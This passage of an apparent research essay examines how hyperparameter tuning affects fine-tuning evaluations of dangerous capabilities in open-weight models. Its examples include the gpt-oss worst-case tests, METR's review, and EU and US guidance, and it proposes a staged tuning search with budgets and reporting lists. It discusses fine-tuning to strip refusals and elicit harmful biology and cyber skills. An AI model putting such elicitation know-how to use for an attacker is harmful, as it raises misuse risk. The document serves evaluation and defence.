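Rewording addresses a possible problem with the data, but a poor learning rate or too few epochs could also have produced the flat result, and the paper reports neither setting. *HarmRLVR* (2025), which compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as ways to make models comply with harmful requests, calls the supervised method highly sensitive to hyperparameters. To avoid an under-tuned baseline, it searched over the learning rate and the length of training before making the comparison. The number of epochs also made a large difference in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments. The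 gpt-oss paper says that it explored supervised fine-tuning only briefly, so the result is weak evidence against the method.

Other evidence in the paper does suggest that gpt-oss had little to gain from cybersecurity training. Reinforcement learning also added little. The model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. After training, it still did not try to use the browser in 74% of cases. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general skills of this kind.

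These failures do not completely rule out under-tuning. In Kopiczko and colleagues' study, some models ran out of space before finishing their answers, and longer training largely fixed the problem. A model that gives up too soon resembles those models, but it is unclear whether longer training would also help with long cybersecurity tasks.

A better-tuned run could plausibly have closed the three-point gap with o3. In the prompt-safety experiments by Alderete and colleagues, a better learning rate alone raised LoRA's validation score by more than three points. But OpenAI judged o3 to be well below High in cybersecurity, and three more points would not have enabled gpt-oss to complete the simulated attacks. Tuning therefore matters much less to the conclusion about cybersecurity than to the ranking against o3.

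The margin is narrower in biology, so an underestimate matters more there. By August 2025 OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that domain, and METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. The paper reports no trial of supervised fine-tuning for biology.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with untrained rivals

OpenAI also compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to estimate how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from open models already available. It had not fine-tuned the other three models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore underestimates what those models could do in the worst case, and they conclude that gpt-oss adds very little risk.

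The rivals' scores are indeed likely to be too low, but the conclusion depends on how far each model's score falls short. Let G and R be the highest scores that an attacker could reach with gpt-oss and with a rival, and let u and v be the amounts by which the tests understate them. The measured lead of gpt-oss is then

(G − u) − (R − v) = (G − R) + (v − u).

If better training would raise the rival's score more than gpt-oss's, the test overstates gpt-oss's lead, and the conclusion is cautious. If it would raise gpt-oss's score more, the test understates the lead. Suppose gpt-oss scores 50% after fine-tuning and a rival scores 47% without it. If better training could bring gpt-oss to 58% and the rival to 51%, the true lead is seven points instead of three.

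OpenAI expects most differences in setup to favour gpt-oss, which is reasonable, since only gpt-oss received extra training. But the lack of fine-tuning matters little for a competing model that would have gained little from it. The cybersecurity training hardly improved gpt-oss, and fine-tuning might also do little for a competing model in some domains.

The team lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival, but fine-tuning even one would have given some idea of v. As a partial substitute, the team tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built by adding browsing, and perhaps further training, to DeepSeek R1.

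Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a protein model whose pretraining data had been filtered to exclude viral proteins, then measured how well its predictions ranked the results of laboratory tests. After 3,000 steps on a mixture of viral and non-viral data, the model had closed 82% of the gap with an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. Even fine-tuning without any viral data closed 63% of the gap. But the filtered model did not catch up with the unfiltered model when both received the same fine-tuning. An assessor who saw only the comparison with the untuned model could have thought the two models nearly equal.

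A comparison with rival models also cannot show how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually bring open models to High capability. If the tests understate each new model's capability, developers could miss the release that crosses the threshold.

### The outside review

Before release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and testing, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

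One of the adopted recommendations concerned hyperparameters. The model card reports that the team agreed with internal researchers on the best settings for maximum performance, and changed them "when necessary". This shows that OpenAI checked its settings, but not which ones it changed or how much the scores moved. A large rise would have shown that the earlier settings were weak and that further tuning might still help, while a very small change would have been reassuring.

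The model card does not name the reviewer who made this recommendation. In its own account, published in October 2025, METR says it made 17 recommendations and describes the six most urgent. These covered topics such as training data, refusals and assumptions about the attacker, and none concerned hyperparameters. METR does not list the other 11, so the hyperparameter recommendation could have come from any of the reviewers. METR reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8.

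OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, which limited how much tuning a reviewer could ask for. If each training run took three days, a search that waited for each result before choosing the next configuration could complete only about six trials. Running trials in parallel would allow more but require more chips.

The timing also made it hard to check the tuning of gpt-oss. METR first received results and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier closed model, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the recommendations. METR then read the published paper to see what had changed. Its list of materials includes no training curves or record of trials for gpt-oss. The review could therefore improve the method, but it was not an independent check of the final runs, and the best settings for o4-mini may not have been the best for gpt-oss.

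METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Readers therefore cannot calculate how large an underestimate would have to be to change the decision.

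The published expert scores give only a rough idea of how large a gain from better tuning would have mattered. METR considered ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. In the model card's results, every model scored below both the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus score (54%). Better tuning would therefore have had to add more than 12 points for gpt-oss to reach 54%. A gain that large seems unlikely if OpenAI's settings were already reasonable, but nobody outside the company knows whether 54% was the threshold.

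### Disclosures in other domain studies

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, disclose more about their training settings. They tested whether harmless chemistry answers from a safeguarded commercial model could make open models better at dangerous chemistry tasks. Their main measure was the share of the open model's gap with the commercial one that fine-tuning closed, which was 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models they trained.

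Every model was trained with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each, using adapters with rank 64 and α = 32. Training lasted four epochs at a learning rate of 2e-5, with cosine decay and 10 warmup steps. The description of the setup gives no batch size, so a reader cannot work out the number of training steps.

The description also mentions no search over these settings. The learning rate of 2e-5 is low compared with the best LoRA rates in the studies described earlier, so 38.8% is best treated as a lower bound. Using one rate for several models is not necessarily a mistake, since O'Neill and colleagues found that about the same LoRA rate suited models of very different sizes.

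Kaunismaa and colleagues studied the training data much more closely. In a separate set of experiments, six ways of choosing the training examples closed between 30.4% and 44.2% of the gap. When the answers came from a newer commercial model, the share rose to 71.1%. Data therefore matters a lot, but these comparisons cannot show whether it matters more than hyperparameters, because the hyperparameters did not vary.

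Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, report how many steps they trained for and how much compute they used. They fine-tuned Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter DNA model whose developers had left one broad class of viruses out of its training data. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 H100-hours, the model predicted sequences from a species missing from the fine-tuning data about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. After 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 H100-hours, its predictions of mutation effects had a correlation of 0.164 with laboratory measurements, up from 0.034 before fine-tuning.

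The model's predictions of mutations improved steadily across several lengths of training, up to the longest run, which suggests that more training might have raised the score further. But on sequences more distantly related to the training data, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement in one of two cases. This failure is more informative because of the success with closely related species, which shows that similar training could work when the data was suitable.

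Wei and colleagues also used a check that does not require fine-tuning. They trained a simple predictor on the unmodified model's internal activations, and it did about as well as a model trained without filtering. An assessor could use such a predictor alongside fine-tuning. If it detects information that the fine-tuned model fails to use, she has reason to suspect her fine-tuning settings.

The clearest reporting of failed runs comes from *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, which tests a new defence against fine-tuning. For a model protected by TAR, it reports the average number of training steps at each learning rate and the variation over three seeds. It also marks where one or all of the runs diverged, so readers can tell whether the defence withstood training or the run broke the model.

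The table compares these disclosures with those of *Deep Ignorance*.

| Study | Training details | Tuning and repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues (gpt-oss) | Method, types of data and attacker's budget, but no learning rate | "Mild" tuning for refusals and early stopping for cybersecurity, but no number of runs, seeds or search size |
| Kaunismaa and colleagues | Learning rate, schedule, epochs, rank and α | One configuration for all models, with several datasets compared |
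| Wei and colleagues | Steps and chip-hours | Scores after several lengths of training |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Steps and cost | Training with and without viral data, and a matched unfiltered model |
| *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* | LoRA rank, α and adapted layers | For TAR, several learning rates with three seeds each and diverged runs marked |
| *HarmRLVR* | Learning rate, epochs and training method | Coarse search, then a finer one, keeping the best checkpoint |
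| *Deep Ignorance* | Learning rate, batch size and steps | Four attacks at one learning rate |

Kaunismaa and colleagues publish their learning rate but describe no search, so readers cannot tell whether they tuned it. OpenAI reports checking its settings but does not disclose them. Because the gpt-oss weights are public, outside researchers could run their own search on harmless proxy tasks and see how much the scores depend on the settings. To judge how close OpenAI's configuration came to the best one, they would also need OpenAI's settings or the results of its trials.

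## What counts as a reasonable tuning search

Under official guidance, developers should test a model with about as much effort as a realistic attacker would use. They have to decide for themselves how many training runs that takes and which learning rates to try, so an assessor has to design a search she can defend.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) makes the most specific demands. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

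Companies that sign this chapter agree to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". The Code lists fine-tuning as an example, along with prompting, tools and more computation at test time. At a minimum, signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". For hyperparameters, this requirement is close to C\*, defined at the start as the best score over every configuration that an attacker has the resources to try.

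Signatories must also give their evaluators enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

All of this would support a thorough tuning search, but the Code's appendix on evaluations does not specify how many training runs to do or what range of values to try for any hyperparameter. The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. That definition is hard to apply to tuning because, as Casper and colleagues point out, researchers do not yet know which attack configurations a test needs to include.

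The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to maximise a model's performance on evaluation tasks through fine-tuning, prompt adjustments or other means. If a threat actor could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, developers should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". An assessor who can run only ten trials could still follow this advice if she treats her score as an underestimate. The draft's recommendations on capability testing do not explain how to estimate the gap.

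The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more practical advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its ten members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. The Network recommends that evaluators split their questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also advises evaluators to start with small runs and record the settings they tried and discarded.

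The Network wrote this advice for prompts and for settings used when a model answers questions, not for training hyperparameters. Most of it also applies to learning rates and epochs, but an assessor should be careful with the percentages. If she has only 200 questions and keeps 20% for the final test, the 95% interval around a score of 50% on those 40 questions is about 15 points either way. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

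The three-way split comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which is meant to help evaluators test models at the upper limit of their abilities. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) distinguishes between "spurious" and "real" failures. Evaluators may correct spurious failures even in the final test. They should make a good-faith effort to reduce real failures on separate development questions, but should not correct any that remain in the final test. For a fine-tuned model, an answer that the scoring program misreads is plausibly a spurious failure, while a wrong answer is a real one.

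### What developers report and promise

Developers' documents are usually less specific than the guidance. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for one recent model each. Five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) had mentioned no elicitation. Fine-tuning tests are especially relevant to three of those five models, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6, because their weights are open.

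Anthropic reported testing "helpful-only" versions of its model, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported extra training of this kind for GPT-5 but did not specify which evaluations used it. The comparison lists tools, prompting and repeated attempts for Google DeepMind, but no fine-tuning. It lists no learning rates or numbers of training runs for any of the eight.

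Developers' safety policies leave similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. It would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the area that covers thresholds, which suggests that even the best practices are still immature.

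These scores measure whether a company has made a commitment in writing, not how well it tests its models. But when a commitment is vague, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the company has kept it. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy. The law may therefore give developers a reason to promise state-of-the-art elicitation rather than, for example, at least 40 trials, because it is harder to prove that they broke the vaguer promise.

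An example policy by METR (2025), based partly on the EU Code, also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins, but someone still has to decide which tuning runs would meet such requirements.

### A search in stages

The assessor should describe the assumed attacker before any training, because the search has no natural end without a budget. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests, it asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about the attacker's computing power, machine-learning expertise and access to data. The assessor could borrow the EU Code's glossary description of a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to 1 million euros. The Code uses this description for people who might steal a model's weights, but the sum is similar to the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for fine-tuning.

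She should also write down the risk threshold, the search ranges and the rule for stopping. Otherwise she could stop early when she hopes for a low score and keep searching when she expects a high one. The International Network considers it best practice to review and approve the planned experiments before anyone starts working with the model. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same for every new model. Where new benchmarks make this difficult, it suggests sharing the updated thresholds before any testing.

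The first training runs vary only the learning rate, because a poor rate can ruin a run whatever the other settings are. The assessor tries rates across a 1,000-fold range, each about three times the last. A finer grid would probably add little, since O'Neill and colleagues found that the loss changed only slightly around the best rate. These runs can be short, perhaps a tenth of the full length, because they are meant to rule out rates that barely change the model or wreck it. If the best rate is at either end of the range, she extends the range.

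She does this separately for LoRA and full-weight training, since either can reveal a capability that the other doesn't. She starts with learning rates about ten times higher for LoRA than for full-weight training.

She then does full-length runs. Longer runs usually favour lower learning rates, so for each method she tries the best rate from the short runs and the two rates below it. Each run starts from the released weights instead of continuing a short run, because the short run's learning rate has already decayed.

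She waits until then to vary the other settings, such as batch size, warmup, number of epochs and LoRA rank. Random trials work well here because usually only a few of these settings matter and she does not know which ones. For each trial, she also draws a learning rate close to the best one so far, since changing the batch size or the number of steps can shift the best rate. If the top score is still rising at the end of training, she does at least one much longer run.

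She then reruns the best two configurations with new seeds. She reruns two in case the first was ahead only because of a lucky seed. The reruns also show how much the score varies, which she needs to know if the result is close to the threshold.

Finally, she picks the saved model with the highest validation score and runs it once on the final test. If a model passes the threshold on the validation questions before the search ends, she can go straight to this step. If the final test confirms the result, she has shown that fine-tuning can bring the model to the threshold, and more trials would only show how far above it the model can score. A long search is therefore most useful for models that keep falling short.

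### Testing the search on a known capability

In a laboratory, a positive control is a sample known to contain what the test is supposed to detect. If the test misses it, a negative result on another sample means little. An assessor can similarly check her tuning search by running it on a model or harmless task for which she already knows what score is reachable.

One way to check a tuning search is to see whether it can restore a harmless skill that the evaluator has locked behind a password in a copy of the model. But such skills are often easy to restore, so a search can pass this check and still be too weak to teach the model anything new.

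To test new learning, she could write several thousand invented facts, such as the geography and history of an imaginary country, and train the model on texts that contain them. Before training, the model should do no better than guessing on questions about these facts. If it learned them all, it would score close to 100% afterwards. If the best model from the search scores only 60%, either the training settings are too weak or the texts teach the facts badly. This control only tests whether the model can learn facts, though, and practical skills such as troubleshooting an experiment may need different settings.

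A more realistic control is a pair of models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The unfiltered model's score is a rough target for the filtered one. Most assessors couldn't afford to pretrain such a pair, but they could use a published one if its models are similar enough to the model under test.

One success on a control is weak evidence that the tuning search is reliable. Even if the search succeeds on five separate controls, the assessor can be 95% confident only that it would succeed on more than about 55% of similar tasks, because a search with a 55% success rate would pass all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). One or two controls are still worth running because they can reveal serious faults.

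The controls may also be easier than the real task. The essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that supervised fine-tuning could fail for ordinary reasons. A model may perform best with strategies unlike any a human would use, so imitating human demonstrations holds it back. It may also need more examples than the assessor has. A control built from clear facts and good examples would reveal neither problem. If the dangerous task involves many steps, the assessor should choose a control that does too, and consider using reinforcement learning on both tasks.

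The International Network recommends comparing the unmodified model's scores with those its developer has published. She can do this before any training, and it takes much less compute. A large difference may mean that her software uses the wrong chat format or has compressed the weights too much. Either fault could also lower every score in her search.

### A budget in numbers

The following budget is an illustration. Suppose the model has 32 billion parameters and a full-length run takes 3,000 steps, with 32 examples of 2,000 tokens in each batch. The run covers 192 million tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the assessor can scale up from the *Deep Ignorance* attack that took 17 hours on two chips:

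34 chip-hours × (32 / 6.9) × (192 / 305) ≈ 99 chip-hours.

The budget rounds this to 100 chip-hours for full-weight training and assumes 70 for LoRA. Short runs of 300 steps take a tenth as long.

| Stage | Trials | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs at seven learning rates for each method | 14 | 119 |
| Full-length runs at three rates for each method | 6 | 510 |
| Random trials of other settings, full-weight training | 12 | 1,200 |
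| One run of three times the usual length | 1 | 300 |
| Four new seeds for each of the best two configurations | 8 | 800 |
| Positive control | 5 | 500 |
| Scoring models on validation and test questions | – | 500 |
| Total | 46 | 3,929 |

The search would cost about $8,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Running continuously on 32 chips, it would take just over five days, well within the 20 business days in the EU Code. If the triple-length run performed best, repeating it with four new seeds would take 1,200 chip-hours instead of 400.

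The 12 random trials have a 93% chance of including at least one configuration from the best 20% of the ranges searched, and a 72% chance of including one from the best 10%. An attacker with $1 million could afford about 5,000 full-length runs at the same price. The assessor cannot run that many, but most of those runs would probably add little, because scores tend to improve more slowly as a search gets longer.

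With a quarter of this budget, she should cut the random trials first, since the learning rate is usually the more important setting. The short runs would still take 119 chip-hours. Full-length runs at two learning rates for each method would take 340, three more seeds for the best full-weight configuration would take 300, and one control run would take 100. That leaves about 120 chip-hours for scoring.

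These figures are for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually costs more because the model generates many attempts at each problem, so the same money would buy fewer trials. Staff time and good training data may cost more than the chips.

### What to report

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft asks developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Its examples include prompts, data processing and settings used when the model answers, but not learning rates or numbers of trials. For a fine-tuning test, a reader also needs to know:

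- the attacker's assumed budget, expertise and access to data
- the training methods, the range searched for each hyperparameter, and the number and length of the trials
- the score of every trial, including those that diverged or that the assessor stopped early
- the final configuration, the number of seeds and the score for each
- the validation score over the course of the longest run
- the size of the validation and test sets, and how many times anyone used the test set
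- how many answers were refusals, unfinished or unreadable
- the results of the positive control
- the threshold, and when the developer set it.

A reader can use these details to judge whether the search was too small or covered the wrong values. If the best learning rate was the highest one tried, for example, a higher rate might have done better. If the assessor used the test set ten times, the reported score is probably too high.

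The exact configuration that worked best in a dangerous domain could help an attacker, so a developer may not want to publish it. Under the EU Code, developers can show that their results are reproducible by securely giving the European AI Office their evaluation data, code and elicitation methods. A developer could therefore publish the size and results of its search and give the details only to the regulator or an outside reviewer.

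METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests before the final runs, in what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a methodology review. To confirm that a search went well, outside reviewers also need to see the final record of trials.

### When a score is close to the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 60%. The model scored 42% before training, and the best fine-tuned version scored 54% on 1,000 test questions. To see whether this six-point gap is large enough, the assessor can estimate how much three sources of error might add:

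- Chance variation in the test questions could account for about 3 points.
- She tried five seeds, and their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points. An attacker who tried 50 seeds could expect a best score about 2 points higher.
- On the positive control, her search achieved only 80% of the possible improvement. If the same is true here, the full improvement would be 12 / 0.8 = 15 points instead of 12, which adds 3.

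Together, these three errors add up to 8 points, which would raise the score from 54% to 62%. This total is deliberately cautious, since all three are unlikely to be this large at once, but a score of 54% still does not safely rule out that the model can reach 60%.

More searching can reduce some of this uncertainty, most likely when the best configuration is at the edge of the search range, the score is still rising at the end of the longest run, one trial did far better than all the others, or some seeds worked while others failed completely. A poor result on the positive control is another strong reason to continue. If none of these signs is present and the last dozen trials have found nothing better, another dozen will probably not change the conclusion.

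A safety margin is more useful for risks that additional trials cannot reduce, such as better training data or methods that nobody has invented yet. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests that developers leave a buffer, partly because threat actors may keep learning how to misuse or improve a model after its release. It recommends a larger buffer when the risk is more severe or less certain. For example, a developer that believes 60% is the dangerous level could set its decision threshold at 50%. Stelling and colleagues also argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

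A margin is not a good substitute for an adequate search, because the right margin depends on how much the search might have underestimated the model's capability. An assessor who has made only one run at one learning rate has little idea how much that is.

The EU Code also requires a margin when a developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged acceptably safe. If the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks, and the developer knows of no important differences that would raise the risk, the developer can skip the outside evaluation. But two models that score equally before fine-tuning may score differently afterwards. For an open-weight model, it would be safer to compare the two after the same tuning search on each.

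### How hard real attackers would search

A developer might object that few attackers would run dozens of carefully planned trials. Someone with a rented chip and a tutorial might try two or three configurations, so a test based on the best of 46 would exaggerate the risk from that person.

This objection has limited force for a mid-sized model. Under the budget above, the search costs less than 1% of the $1 million that OpenAI's assumed attacker could spend, and trying several learning rates is ordinary practice. The assessor can also report the expected best score for 1, 3, 10 and 40 random trials, so that readers who think attackers would make only a few attempts can use the figures for fewer trials. These estimates are valid only if every trial samples the same ranges at random, which rules out the later stages of a planned search because they depend on earlier results.

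Attackers may not need to do the training themselves. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker excluded the case of a biology start-up retraining the model extensively and releasing the new weights. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. If one skilled group publishes an improved version, people who have never trained a model can download it. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-equipped group likely to share its model, even if that group intends no harm.

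The objection is stronger when a developer uses private training software or data that outsiders could not obtain. The developer should then report a second result based on public tools and data, so that readers can see how much the first result depends on the private ones.

### Searching on very large models

A search like this becomes expensive for the largest models. If a model uses ten times as many parameters per token, the same 46 trials would take about 39,000 chip-hours and cost nearly $80,000. A large developer could still afford that, but a university or small non-profit might not.

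Tuning a smaller model from the same family and reusing its settings can save money, but it is risky to assume that every setting transfers. The approach has some support, since O'Neill and colleagues found that the best LoRA learning rate was about the same for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. However, longer pretraining can lower the best learning rate, and a safeguard like TAR can make a model unstable at rates that suit an ordinary model of the same size.

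It is better to use the small model to narrow the search than to replace it. An assessor could run the full sweep on the small model, then try the best learning rate on the large model, along with rates three times as high and a third as high. If the large model also does best at the middle rate, the settings have probably transferred well. If it does better at the higher or lower rate, the assessor should search further in that direction.

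A developer can also shorten an outside assessor's search by sharing a version of the model that does not refuse, so that she can use her trials to add skill instead of removing refusals. The EU Code already requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access to the versions with the fewest safety measures. This access gives the assessor an advantage over an attacker, but usually a small one, because removing refusals takes little work.

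The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests a similar approach for teams that test safeguards with fewer resources than a real attacker. Developers can compensate by giving the team extra access to the model or by dividing a complex task into parts. For fine-tuning, they could provide the best settings from their own training. The assessor would still need to check those settings, because settings chosen to make a good product may preserve refusals while weakening dangerous skills.

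### New methods after release

Assessors usually have weeks, while attackers can keep working on a published model for years. *The Elicitation Game* points out that researchers have brought out hidden capabilities in many models, sometimes long after release. Computing power may also get cheaper, and if its price halves, an attacker can run twice as many trials on the same budget.

A larger search before release can include more configurations of today's methods, but not methods that people will discover later. A safety margin can allow for some of that progress, though nobody knows how much to expect.

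Developers can also test the model again after release. The UK's AI Security Institute lists new ways of eliciting capabilities or getting around safeguards as possible reasons to test again. Retesting takes less work if the earlier trials were well recorded, because the assessor can compare the new method with the previous best result without repeating the whole search.

However, retesting cannot undo a release. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b alone was downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A worrying result could still alert people who work on defences and influence the decision about the next model. A developer can learn more before the decision becomes irreversible by first offering the model through its own servers, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests, and publishing the weights later.

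### Spending on data instead

Results from *TamperBench* and from Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that an assessor may get more from better training data than from more trials. This may be especially true once further trials have mostly stopped improving her results.

But a basic search costs little compared with good data. The *Deep Ignorance* team spent more than $200,000 on its proxy datasets and their tests, about 25 times the cost of the 46 trials in the illustration. It would make little sense to spend that much on data and then train on it at a single, untested learning rate.

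Poor tuning can also make good data look useless. If the learning rate is too low, a model will improve very little on any dataset, and the assessor may wrongly conclude that better examples do not help. She should do the short learning-rate runs first, use the best settings to compare datasets, and then test a few rates again on the dataset that performs best. In the illustration, three short runs for each method would take only about 50 chip-hours.
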